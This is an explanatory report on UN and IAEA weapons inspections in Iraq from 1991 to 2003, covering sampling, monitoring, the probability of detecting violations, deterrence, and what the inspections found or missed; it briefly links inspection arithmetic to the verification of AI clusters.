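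UNMOVIC's computer specialists copied files at some sites and searched them for key words. They found useful information about purchases for the missile programme but had too few translators to keep up. In early 2003 the IAEA obtained a huge amount of data from Iraqi trading companies, which Kelley says helped refute Western claims that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme. UNMOVIC's missile, biological and chemical teams had declined to take part. On an earlier occasion, the IAEA seized 8-inch floppy disks but had no machine to read them, so it contracted Iraq's own National Monitoring Directorate to extract and translate the files. The version the Iraqis supplied contained dull administrative material.

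Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the ground and records the echoes from buried objects and empty spaces. UNMOVIC used it to check governments' reports of underground facilities and found nothing significant. The equipment requires a specialist team and a fairly precise location, so it can help test a tip about one building but is of little use for searching a country.

### Taking samples and keeping them secure

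UNMOVIC screened samples at the site and again at a laboratory in Baghdad, then had certified outside laboratories confirm the results. Where possible, inspectors divided each sample into four portions. Two went to separate outside laboratories, one went to Iraq, and UNMOVIC kept the last as a reference. Iraq could test its own portion if it disputed a result, and UNMOVIC could test the reference portion if the laboratories disagreed.

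Samples also needed a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who had held each one from collection to analysis. Without it, Iraq could claim that somebody had tampered with a sample or swapped it. UNMOVIC owned the samples and the laboratories' raw data, and it alone was responsible for the conclusions. This mattered because some of the laboratories belonged to governments with strong views about Iraq.

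Splitting a sample does not help if it is already contaminated, because every portion will give the same false result. Kelley reports that cross-contamination at the IAEA led to false accusations against Iraq, after which the agency developed much stricter precautions. In South Africa, inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a site for testing explosives, and traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium. Portable chemical detectors were also prone to false alarms. The alarms alerted inspectors to take precautions, but in most cases no chemical weapon was present.

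### How inspectors established that Iraq had made VX

VX is a nerve agent so toxic that a small drop on the skin can kill. In 1991 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research on it. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of a much larger effort, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes of VX and 60 tonnes of its key precursors, the chemicals from which it is made. It had also acquired about 650 tonnes of other precursors. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed all the VX and key precursors in 1991, along with 150 tonnes of the other precursors and the relevant records.

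UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) describes how inspectors built the case from several kinds of evidence, none of which was sufficient alone.

| Evidence | What it contributed | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement data | Iraq had bought large quantities of precursors | Whether it had turned them into VX |
| Former suppliers | Confirmation of the purchases | What happened after delivery |
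| Document searches | Some records of work on VX | How much the missing records would add |
| Interviews with scientists and technicians | Gaps in Iraq's declarations | Whether the witnesses were free to fill them |
| Defectors | Information on putting VX into weapons | Whether their accounts were reliable |
| Sampling | Chemicals left behind when VX breaks down | How much VX Iraq had made, and what became of it |

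UNSCOM obtained laboratory evidence of VX only in 1997, when it found breakdown products on process equipment. It had already established that Iraq had made VX and had identified the plant. The traces were strong physical confirmation, but inspectors had needed the earlier evidence to know where to look. UNMOVIC concluded that inspectors should take samples routinely from the start, rather than to check existing suspicions.

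Sampling was less successful in settling whether Iraq had loaded VX into missiles, which Iraq denied. Inspectors first examined fragments of the warheads Iraq had secretly destroyed in 1992, but did not sample them thoroughly until 1998. One national laboratory then found VX breakdown products on some fragments, and Iraq disputed the result. Later that year three national laboratories analysed samples from other fragments. All three found a compound used in decontamination, and one found a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent, though not necessarily VX.

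These results do not necessarily conflict, because the laboratories tested different fragments. But the later tests did not confirm the first, and a decontamination compound suggests only that someone had cleaned the metal. The warhead evidence was therefore much weaker than the evidence that Iraq had produced VX. UNMOVIC introduced its rules on split samples and multiple laboratories in light of this experience.

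The danger from the missing VX also depended on how long it stayed stable. UNMOVIC's reviewers report that Iraq's VX was so impure that it decomposed within days or weeks. Iraq also had an intermediate product, "Dibis", that could last for months and needed only one more step to become VX, although a batch from April 1990 had deteriorated within two days. UNMOVIC could not determine whether Iraq had mastered industrial production, and VX was still on its list of unresolved issues in March 2003.

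### Why a negative sample proves little

Inspectors first visited Al Hakam in September 1991 and took several samples from its equipment. One national laboratory tested them for biological warfare agents and reported negative results. Teams returned in 1992, 1993 and 1994 and remained suspicious, but found no proof that Iraq had used the plant for weapons. Iraq had in fact produced thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there.

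Iraq had decontaminated buildings, reconfigured equipment and removed records at its biological production sites before any inspector arrived. The inspectors sampled only a few points at Al Hakam, and UNMOVIC thinks wider sampling around the factory might have detected something. Laboratories in 1991 also had difficulty analysing biological samples that contained disinfectant. With better techniques, samples from that period later tested positive for the strain of anthrax Iraq had used. UNMOVIC's reviewers recommend keeping portions of samples for 15 years so that laboratories can retest them.

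A negative result is stronger evidence of compliance when the test was more likely to detect a violation. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors think a factory has a 50% chance of having made a banned agent, and that their sampling never gives a false positive. If the sampling would detect the agent 30% of the time after a thorough clean-up, a negative result reduces the probability that the factory made it only to about 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). If the sampling would detect it 95% of the time, the same result reduces that probability to about 5%.

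Inspectors could also misjudge a site that they had visited but not sampled. From 1991 to 1995 they visited the foot-and-mouth disease vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and recognised that it could produce biological agents. They concluded that it was legitimate because Iraq had not modified the original design, and they took no samples before Iraq admitted in 1995 to making agents there. Iraq had needed to change very little, so the plant's appearance was poor evidence of what it had produced.

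Negative samples are stronger evidence when an activity leaves traces that are hard to contain. The IAEA tested Iraq's waterways extensively for signs of secret plutonium production. This requires a reactor and a chemical separation plant, both of which are likely to release detectable material. Kelley considers the negative results good evidence that Iraq had no such programme. A few negative swabs from a scrubbed fermenter would be weaker evidence.

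## Monitoring dual-use plants and deciding how often to inspect

From 1994, while still searching for hidden weapons, UNSCOM and the IAEA also tried to monitor vaccine plants, missile workshops and other dual-use sites throughout Iraq. They had far more sites than inspectors, so they had to decide which sites to visit, how often, and how much to rely on cameras and paperwork.

### Baselines and declarations

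Inspectors can't recognise a change at a factory unless they know what was there before. Iraq submitted its first monitoring declarations in mid-January 1994. According to the United Nations, UNSCOM combined them with its own findings to list the sites, equipment and materials it would monitor, and then began baseline inspections of every site. Each inspection led to a protocol that set out how often inspectors should return, what they should check and whether sensors or cameras would help. The list eventually included more than 300 sites.

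In another report that year, the United Nations (1994) warned that without a full picture of Iraq's past programmes and current dual-use equipment, UNSCOM could not be sure it was monitoring everything it should, and would need more inspections to fill the gaps. UNSCOM's picture was incomplete in 1994, because Iraq did not admit to its biological weapons until the following year.

In *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, Iraq complained that UNSCOM's list included many sites without satisfactory technical reasons. Some may well have been marginal, but UNMOVIC later counted about 30 facilities that had contributed to the biological programme, including universities and a company that made animal vaccines. Few of these facilities would have looked suspicious on technical grounds alone.

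Iraq had to send a new declaration for most monitored sites every six months. Inspectors could compare it with earlier ones and with the activity they saw at the site. UNMOVIC's reviewers found this useful but admitted that much of the information was "collected and never used". UNSCOM had asked for almost everything because it reasoned that discarding data is easier than going back for it. Its staff then had to log and file the results, and few came to know the declarations well. Inspectors also disagreed about what some phrases on the forms covered, such as "capable of being modified".

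The reviewers recommend shorter forms built around choke points, meaning equipment that a weapons programme needs, cannot replace and cannot easily disguise. This approach suits missiles, because Iraq could build launchers and airframes but never managed to make reliable Scud-sized engines or complete gyroscopes, so inspectors could concentrate on the engines and gyroscopes. Chemical and biological work has fewer choke points. Iraq had made militarily significant amounts of chemical agent by running several pilot-scale units side by side, and under sanctions it learned to build its own spray driers. Inspectors who checked only large or imported equipment would have missed both.

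### Resident teams and cameras

UNSCOM's resident monitoring teams worked from the Canal Hotel in Baghdad, usually for 90 to 100 days at a time. They could return to a factory without waiting for a new mission to assemble abroad. Tucker reports that the Baghdad centre also watched dozens of dual-use factories by closed-circuit video.

The cameras generally worked, but UNSCOM had positioned some of them poorly. Bright sunlight blinded some at certain times of day, and dust covered lenses. Power cuts left rooms dark at night, and heat blocked the signal at some sites. Reviewing the pictures also took considerable time and staff.

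Iraq often avoided using a machine that had a camera pointed at it. This stopped the work if Iraq had no other machine that could do it, but if Iraq had a second machine, the work might only have moved out of sight. Cameras that recorded vehicles entering and leaving were harder to avoid. They gave inspectors some idea of how busy a site was, and sometimes showed staff preparing for an inspection that was supposed to be a surprise.

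UNMOVIC's reviewers found cameras more useful at missile sites than at biological ones. This is probably because missile work involves large, distinctive objects, whereas a fermenter looks much the same whatever is growing inside it.

### Missile tests and tags

Iraq could still legally develop missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so inspectors attended its flight tests and its static tests, in which the engine fires while fixed to a stand. One group was camping in the desert to observe a test in December 1998 when UNSCOM ordered its staff out of the country.

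A flight test shows only how far a missile flew in one configuration. The same missile will fly further with a lighter warhead, more fuel or a longer burn, and a developer can change all of these later. Resolution 687 did not specify the payload or flight conditions for its range limit. UNMOVIC therefore asked an international panel to assess the Al Samoud-2, which Iraq had developed while inspectors were absent. The panel studied the missile's design as well as its flight results and concluded that it was inherently capable of exceeding the limit. For another missile, the Al Fatah, experts had computer simulations but too little design information to reach a conclusion.

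Inspectors also tagged missile hardware so they could check on later visits whether Iraq had removed or exchanged it. Permitted missiles needed tags too, because Iraq had converted some SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles to hit ground targets before 1991, and UNMOVIC thought it could easily have converted more. Iraq therefore faced restrictions on reusing parts from permitted missiles.

### Tracking imports under Resolution 1051

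In March 1996 the Security Council approved an export/import mechanism in Resolution 1051. The supplier and Iraq each had to report any sale of listed dual-use goods, and inspectors compared the two reports. They checked the goods at the border or a central customs depot and again after Iraq had installed them, then returned later to see whether they were still there.

UNMOVIC's reviewers describe the mechanism as an enormous benefit. Iraq also welcomed it, because it let Iraq import some equipment that suppliers might otherwise have refused to sell. Few other parts of the regime gave Iraq any reason to cooperate.

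The mechanism was weaker against deliberate evasion, because a smuggler and his customer would both report nothing. It also did not cover equipment that Iraq made for itself, so inspectors had to visit the workshops that could build fermenters and driers. The reviewers add that import reports and site declarations should cover the same list of goods. Otherwise a machine might appear in only one set of records for innocent reasons.

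### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and in Utah

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a different kind of monitoring in the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which the Soviet Union assembled at Votkinsk. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, so it was hard to tell from satellite images which missile was leaving the factory.

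Continuous portal monitoring solved this by stationing inspectors permanently at the factory's exits. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. Each government accepted the intrusion in return for the right to inspect the other, whereas Iraq never had a reciprocal right.

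The arrangement revealed less than a search of the factory would have, because the inspectors needed to know only what came out and did not have to enter the workshops. It also left no gaps between visits in which the host could cheat. But it covered one declared plant in each country and could not detect an assembly line somewhere else. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a British verification organisation, lists it as an INF measure alongside satellites, data exchanges, limits on where missiles could be and on-site inspections.

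Portal monitoring would have been much less useful at most Iraqi sites, because a worker could carry out a seed culture of anthrax in a pocket, while a missile stage is too large to remove unnoticed. Staffing would also have been an obstacle, since thirty inspectors at each of 300 sites would have meant 9,000 people.

### The chance of finding a violation

Most inspectorates can visit only a sample of their sites in any period. Suppose there are N sites, v of them are in violation, and inspectors choose n at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(a, b) means the number of ways to choose b things from a. Of these, C(N − v, n) contain only innocent sites. The chance of missing every violation is therefore:

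C(N − v, n) / C(N, n)

If four of 400 sites are violating and inspectors visit 100, the formula for the chance that they visit none of the four reduces to (300 × 299 × 298 × 297) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397), because each violating site in turn must be among the 300 unvisited sites. This is about 0.315, so the chance of visiting at least one violating site is 68.5%.

Visiting a site does not guarantee recognising the violation. If inspectors recognise it half the time, each violating site has roughly a 12.5% chance of exposure (a one-in-four chance of a visit, multiplied by a half). The chance that all four escape is about 0.875 to the fourth power, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of detection. (The same arithmetic applies to checking a sample of the workloads on an AI cluster.)

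| 400 sites, 100 visited at random | Chance of finding at least one violation |
|---|---|
| Four violating sites, always recognised | 68.5% |
| Four violating sites, recognised half the time | 41% |
| One violating site, always recognised | 25% |
| One violating site, recognised half the time | 12.5% |

Repeated inspections help if each visit has an independent chance of detecting a violation. At 12.5% a round, twelve rounds would expose a single violating site with a probability of about 80%. But inspectors who don't know what to look for will probably miss it every time, as they did at the Al Dawrah vaccine plant. UNMOVIC's reviewers point out that the plant's regular workers must have noticed new walls and a new employer paying their wages, yet inspectors never questioned them. A few interviews might have revealed more than another dozen tours of the building.

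### Intelligence and relocation

Inspectors rarely choose sites at random if they have any information. Suppose there is one violating site, and analysts draw up a list of 120 suspect sites that has an 80% chance of including it. If inspectors use their 100 visits on that list, they have a 67% chance of reaching the violating site (0.8 × 100/120), compared with 25% if they choose at random.

A poor list can be worse than none. If the list has only a 10% chance of including the site, the same 100 visits have about an 8% chance of reaching the site. Something like this happened with Iraq's biological programme. Governments referred various suspect sites to the inspectors, but UNMOVIC found that none of those inspected had been part of the programme. The referrals did not include Al Hakam, Al Dawrah or Al Fudaliyah, where Iraq had produced agents. An inspectorate should therefore keep some visits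 for sites that nobody suspects.

The host can also reduce the chance of detection by clearing sites before inspectors arrive. In the case with four violating sites and 50% recognition, if Iraq gets enough warning to clear half of those sites, the chance of detection falls from 41% to about 23%.

Moving a single machine between visits makes it harder to find. Inspectors who search all 400 sites are certain to find a machine that stays in place, provided they would recognise it. If the host moves it to a random site before each visit, 400 visits have only a 63% chance of finding it. A host that knows which buildings inspectors have finished with can lower that chance further by hiding the machine in one of them. Inspectors can counter this by returning to sites they have already searched. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003, so about 320 of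 them were repeats.

A host that relocates evidence risks having it seen in transit. Inspectors photographed Iraq's enrichment equipment in June 1991 only because Iraq was trying to move it. Aircraft and cameras that monitor traffic can therefore help even when they reveal nothing about activity indoors.

### How likely detection must be to deter cheating

Whether a 41% chance of detection is enough depends on what the government stands to gain or lose. Let G be its gain from cheating undetected and L its loss if caught, both compared with complying. If p is the probability of detection, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when:

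p > G / (G + L)

If a government would gain 10 units from an undetected violation and lose 40 if caught, the chance of detection must exceed 10/50, or 20%, to deter it. A 41% chance is therefore more than enough. If the penalty were only 2 units, the threshold would rise to 10/12, or 83%. Even inspectors who recognised every violation at the plants they visited would fall short of that, with a 68.5% chance of detection.

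Deterrence depends on the government's own expectations. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will impose the 40-unit penalty, its expected loss is 4 units and the threshold is 71%. In that case, making punishment credible may deter more than hiring more inspectors.

The condition also helps an inspectorate decide which sites to visit most. With the same 40-unit penalty, deterring cheating at a large plant, where it would gain 10 units, requires a 20% chance of detection. At a small laboratory, where cheating would gain 2 units, about 5% is enough. If inspectors recognise violations half the time, the chance of a visit must be twice as high, which means 40% for each large plant and about 10% for each laboratory. Visiting all sites equally often would therefore waste visits on the laboratories.

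Mathematicians have studied these problems since the early 1960s as inspection games, in which the inspector and the host each anticipate the other. In 1962 Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed an inspector with fewer inspections than periods in which the host might cheat. The simplest case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the host tries to minimise that score. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with a probability of one third. If the inspector always chose the same period, the host could cheat in the other without being caught.

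Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by publicly committing to an inspection plan. Without a commitment, an inspector who believes the host is complying has a reason to skip inspections to save money, and a host who expects this has a reason to cheat. This supports fixing inspection budgets in advance while keeping sites and dates secret.

These models are better for comparing inspection plans than for predicting behaviour. Nobody can measure G and L, and a leader who believes his survival depends on a weapon may accept almost any risk. The sampling formula also requires a complete list of sites, because a plant that is not on the list has no chance of a random visit. The simple condition ignores both timing and false alarms. Detection may be of little use once a weapon is ready. If 2% of visits to innocent sites led to a mistaken accusation, 100 such visits would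 produce about two, and governments might soon stop believing the inspectors.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

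Suppose, for illustration, that there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random and always recognised a test would have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. By the deterrence condition, three visits would be enough only if the cheating government expected to lose about 16 times what it could gain, while seven would be enough at about six times. If better seismology reduced the unexplained tremors to ten, three visits would have a 30% chance of finding the test, which is a bigger improvement than increasing the visits from three to seven.

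Technical work can narrow the range in this way, but it cannot determine how large a risk of cheating is acceptable. Each visit also gave the other side an opportunity for espionage, so using more visits to reduce the risk of cheating increased the risk of spying. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. This seems right, since the two governments were facing the same seismology. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

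## What inspections in Iraq detected, missed and deterred

Inspectors in Iraq supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of weapons, almost all of which Iraq had declared. On their own, they mostly discovered programmes that Iraq had denied having. Iraq kept some secrets from them for years, and in early 2003 they still could not say with confidence that it had disarmed, although it largely had.

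### Results by weapon type

The Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* tabulates figures from UNSCOM's last accounting, a 1997 IAEA report and UNMOVIC's later work, along with other inspection results.

| Type | Declared by Iraq | Destroyed or removed under inspection | Uncovered by inspectors | Missed for years or never resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
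| Nuclear | No weapons-usable material in April 1991; an enrichment programme that July | All known weapons-usable material, by February 1994; known enrichment plants and their main equipment | Enrichment and bomb design work, 1991 | A crash programme to build a bomb from reactor fuel, until August 1995 |
| Chemical | 127,941 filled and empty munitions; 412.5 tonnes of bulk agent left after the 1991 war | 40,048 munitions and 411 tonnes of bulk agent, mostly by 1994 | Large-scale work on VX, by 1995 | 1.5 tonnes of VX; 550 mustard shells |
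| Biological | Nothing in April 1991; eventually 30,175 litres of agents, 25 filled warheads and 157 filled bombs | The Al Hakam factory and about 28 tonnes of growth medium, 1996 | Production of agents, 1995 | Filled weapons, until August 1995; 29 of the bombs; the true quantity of agents |
| Missiles | 819 imported Scuds | 48 Scuds, before 1993; 72 Al Samoud-2 missiles, 2003 | Most of about 380 smuggled engines, 2002–2003 | Secret gyroscope purchases, until November 1995; seven Iraqi-built missiles |

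Many of these figures depend on Iraq's own declarations. In the accounting that the United Nations published in 1999, UNSCOM warned that it had often started from Iraq's declared total without verifying it. UNSCOM thought it impossible to draw up a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figure for either side of the balance. The Australian compilers call their own summary of the biological figures "all but meaningless".

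The amount missing also depends on which claims one accepts. The Australian compilation gives the shortfall in chemical munitions as 5,629 in one place and 24,177 in another. Most of the difference is 15,900 empty munitions that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own, which only the higher figure counts as missing. Governments could have cited the higher figure to argue for keeping sanctions or the lower one to argue for lifting them.

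### What Iraq surrendered and what inspectors uncovered

Blix (2003) pointed out in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that Iraq had declared almost all the weapons UNSCOM destroyed. From about 1994, UNSCOM's disarmament work dealt almost exclusively with equipment and factories. In an interview with Pomper and Kerr in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, Blix went further and said that UNSCOM had hardly ever found anything that was really concealed.

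Counting everything Iraq declared as a voluntary surrender understates how useful the inspectors were. Iraq often declared something because inspectors already had evidence of it, or because it expected them to find it. It admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents, after UNSCOM's accounting for growth medium.

Iraq could also hide a larger programme by handing over a small part of it. In August 1991 it gave the first biological team about 70 unused vials of microbes from foreign culture collections, including anthrax, and said that its work had never gone beyond the laboratory. According to UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003), Iraq had spent the summer removing traces of the weapons programme from its production sites while keeping the equipment. After Iraq admitted to the programme, UNSCOM had it destroy the whole Al Hakam complex in 1996, with more than 300 pieces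 of equipment, and about 40 pieces from the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah.

IAEA inspectors removed the material Iraq needed for a plan to build a nuclear bomb before they knew about the plan. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its research reactor fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards, and use it in a bomb. The IAEA learned of this only in August 1995. By then it had taken all the fuel out of the country, despite objections from environmental groups in France and Russia, which Kelley says called it "nuclear waste". The last shipment went to Russia in February 1994, according to the Arms Control Association.

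To explain how the IAEA came to understand the rest of the nuclear programme, Kelley stresses the documents that inspectors seized in September 1991. Blix credits long discussions with Jaffar, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist, and patient research by Maurizio Zifferero, who led the Action Team. The two accounts are compatible, since interviewers can use a seized progress report to ask specific questions.

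Iraq kept other equipment hidden while inspectors worked nearby. Before UNSCOM arrived in 1991, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant. It moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996, and UNSCOM supervised their destruction in 1997. Iraq could not have made chemical weapons with the equipment while it was packed in containers, but could have unpacked it after the inspectors left.

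### UNMOVIC and the IAEA in 2002–2003

Inspectors resumed work on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited before, and 237 IAEA inspections at 148 sites, 27 of them new. Blix recalled that Iraq never denied UNMOVIC access. Private interviews were harder to arrange, and UNMOVIC conducted 14 of the 54 it requested.

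Inspectors found little of importance outside the missile programme. They found 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical agents, and Iraq reported four more. They also found a component of a cluster munition, some modified fuel tanks that might have sprayed chemical or biological agents, and no more than a litre of a chemical used to make mustard gas. In the missile programme, Iraq had declared importing 131 engines of a type it used in the Al Samoud-2, but inspectors found another 231, and UNMOVIC eventually put the total at about 380. Iraq had bought them all outside the UN's import system.

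UNMOVIC ruled the Al Samoud-2 missile illegal and began supervising its destruction on 1 March. According to a joint press statement published by the IAEA (2003), 72 missiles and 47 warheads had been destroyed by 17 March. Blix later said that 50 of the 75 deployed missiles had been destroyed, so the total of 72 presumably includes missiles that had not reached the army. He added that 98% of the engines were still intact when the inspectors left.

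UNMOVIC's judgements over these weeks were cautious. On 14 February, Blix told the Council that inspectors had found no banned weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions, and that sample results so far were consistent with Iraq's declarations (*Report by Hans Blix*). The *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003), dated two weeks later, described the results in terms of disarmament as "very limited so far". At UNMOVIC's next Council briefing, on 7 March, Blix called the destruction of the missiles the first substantial disarmament since the mid-1990s.

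The IAEA came closer to a conclusion than UNMOVIC did. On 7 March it reported no sign of banned nuclear activity at any site it had inspected, and no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990 or aluminium tubes for centrifuges. It was still reviewing Iraq's purchases of magnets. UNMOVIC had to consider whether anyone had kept as little as a few drums of anthrax. The IAEA's task was easier because it had already removed Iraq's weapons-usable material, and a new nuclear programme would have needed large, distinctive plants.

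Blix nearly made a serious mistake about anthrax. He told Pomper and Kerr that he came very close to asserting that Iraq still had some, because UNMOVIC had strong indications that it had not destroyed all of its stock in 1991. After going through the evidence with his scientists, he decided that it was not compelling. In a 2005 addendum to its report, the US-led Iraq Survey Group gave a likely explanation, which was that Iraqi scientists had dumped some anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened of him to tell anyone.

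Iraq's late cooperation partly settled whether it had destroyed its biological bombs as it claimed. In February 2003 it began digging at the Al Aziziyah firing range, where it said it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs filled with biological agents. Including those UNSCOM had excavated earlier, 128 were recovered. The liquid in two bombs tested positive for anthrax, and in November, eight months after the invasion, UNMOVIC reported that its genetic type matched the strain Iraq had declared. Together, the recovered bombs and test results were good evidence for Iraq's account.

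### What investigators learned after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group published its main report in October 2004. According to UNMOVIC's *Nineteenth quarterly report* (2004), the group found no stocks of banned weapons and no revived programmes, though it could not exclude small remnants. The group concluded that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. It also judged that Iraq effectively gave up hope of obtaining advanced biological weapons quickly once UNSCOM had Al Hakam destroyed.

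The group found things that inspectors had missed. Iraq's intelligence service had kept a set of secret laboratories throughout the inspection years to test poisons, mainly for use in intelligence operations. Engineers had also designed ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, some of which clustered several SA-2 engines. None of these designs reached production. UNMOVIC had looked for clustering because the Al Samoud-2's body was wide enough for two engines side by side, but had found no evidence. This failure is unsurprising, since drawings on an engineer's computer are much harder to find than a test stand, but inspectors could not have ruled out such work.

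Chivers (2014) reported in *The Secret Casualties of Iraq's Abandoned Chemical Weapons* that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011. All dated from before 1991, and many were corroded. They injured soldiers who handled them, but they were not the active arsenal that governments had described before the war.

Captured Iraqi records supported one of UNSCOM's most important findings. The Iraq Survey Group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* describes documents that list serial numbers for all 819 of Iraq's Scuds, apparently in an attempt to account for them. Iraq had reportedly never shown these documents to the UN. UNSCOM was right to suspect Iraq of withholding records, but at least some of them would apparently have helped Iraq's case.

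UNMOVIC was more sceptical of the group's claims about Iraq's intentions. The group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan. UNMOVIC objected that the published report often gave no evidence for these judgements, and it could not examine the underlying interviews and documents. The group relied heavily on Iraqi officials, many of whom UN inspectors had already interviewed. By 2004 those officials no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein, but some may have wanted to shift responsibility onto him.

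The invasion also ended the monitoring of equipment that was still dangerous. Scrap dealers took missile engines abroad, where 23 turned up in Jordan and 22 in Rotterdam. UNMOVIC could no longer account for about 800 pieces of declared chemical equipment at Al Qaa Qaa, a large weapons complex. In December 2002, inspectors at Muthanna, Iraq's former chemical weapons plant, had found a concrete-sealed bunker intact with damaged sarin rockets inside. The Iraq Survey Group later found that someone had broken into every sealed structure at the site.

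### Why Western intelligence was wrong

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about these weapons.

One error was to treat missing items as existing weapons, which was tempting because Iraq had lied so often. Blix had warned explicitly against this. A lawyer, he observed that a court may not assume a defendant is guilty just because he was guilty last time. He was surprised that so many in the American military expected to find chemical weapons almost as soon as they crossed the border, and thought they had paid little attention to the inspectors' reports.

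The agencies also had poor sources. After the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had few ways to check defectors' stories or satellite images on the ground. According to the commission, the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came largely from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. After the invasion, American officials announced that they had found such laboratories on trailers, but the Iraq Survey Group later judged that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen.

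Blix took the story of mobile laboratories seriously because the IAEA had caught Iraq moving enrichment equipment on trucks in 1991. UNMOVIC was working on ways to check vehicles on the roads. An Iraqi official told Blix that the risk of collisions alone would have deterred Iraq from driving biological agents around. Blix understood the point but did not dismiss the possibility.

By March 2003 the inspections had produced evidence against the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Blix said that UNMOVIC had visited many sites on tips from several countries' agencies and found something in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction. To use invented figures, if each tip independently had a 20% chance of leading inspectors to a banned weapon, the chance that 20 visits would all fail would be about 1% (0.8^20). The real calculation would be less clear, because Iraq might have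 emptied some of the sites and several tips might have come from the same bad source. Even so, the repeated failures should have made governments doubt their sources more than they did.

### Evidence that inspections deterred Iraq

UNMOVIC concluded that inspections had deterred Iraq from resuming banned work after 1991. Its main evidence was that Iraq had tried to hide some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but stopped them once monitoring was fully running, and that it resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no UNMOVIC or UNSCOM inspectors were in the country. Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis also told interviewers that the inspections had been a deterrent. UNMOVIC was judging its own work and that of its predecessor, so its conclusion needs checking against what else was happening in Iraq.

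| Period | Inspectors | Other pressures | Banned activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | Visiting teams, with monitoring not yet fully running | Sanctions; air strikes in 1993 | Concealed missile projects; biological equipment kept |
| 1994–1998 | Visiting teams and resident monitors | Sanctions, with limited oil sales from late 1996 | Missile projects halted; secret gyroscope purchases in 1995 |
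| 1999–2002 | None, apart from limited nuclear safeguards visits | Sanctions, with larger oil sales | Missile work beyond the range limit; no revived nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme found later |
| November 2002–March 2003 | Full inspections | Sanctions and the threat of invasion | Al Samoud-2 programme given up under UNMOVIC's orders |

Missiles are the best evidence of deterrence, because Iraq's behaviour changed both when monitoring began and when it ended. UNMOVIC found that work on solid-fuel missiles had increased substantially since late 1998. Iraq had widened the Al Samoud from 500 to 760 millimetres, repaired two casting chambers left over from a banned missile, and bought modern guidance components abroad. Inspectors visiting the workshops every few weeks would have had a good chance of noticing at least the wider airframe and the imported engines.

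The missile evidence has weaknesses. Iraq formally accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, after American-led air strikes that January and while it was hoping for relief from sanctions. The same change of policy might have led it both to admit the monitors and to stop the projects. The Al Samoud-2 was also a permitted type of missile that exceeded the range limit, and Iraq itself declared that several test flights had done so. Exceeding a range limit is a much smaller step than restarting a nuclear weapons programme.

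Monitoring did not stop all banned missile activity either. UNMOVIC says Iraq engaged in it "only" between 1999 and 2002, which is hard to reconcile with UNMOVIC's own account of 1992 and 1993. It also conflicts with Iraq's secret purchase of banned gyroscopes, which came to light in November 1995, when resident monitors had been in Baghdad for more than a year. UNSCOM acknowledged in 1999 that documents from Kamel's farm had shown prohibited activities continuing "even under the Commission's monitoring".

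Kamel's testimony deserves some weight because he had run the weapons programmes and knew what Iraq had given up. But he had just defected and was talking to the inspectors, so he had reason to tell them that their work mattered. The changes in the missile programme are better evidence than his explanation for them.

### Other explanations for Iraq's restraint

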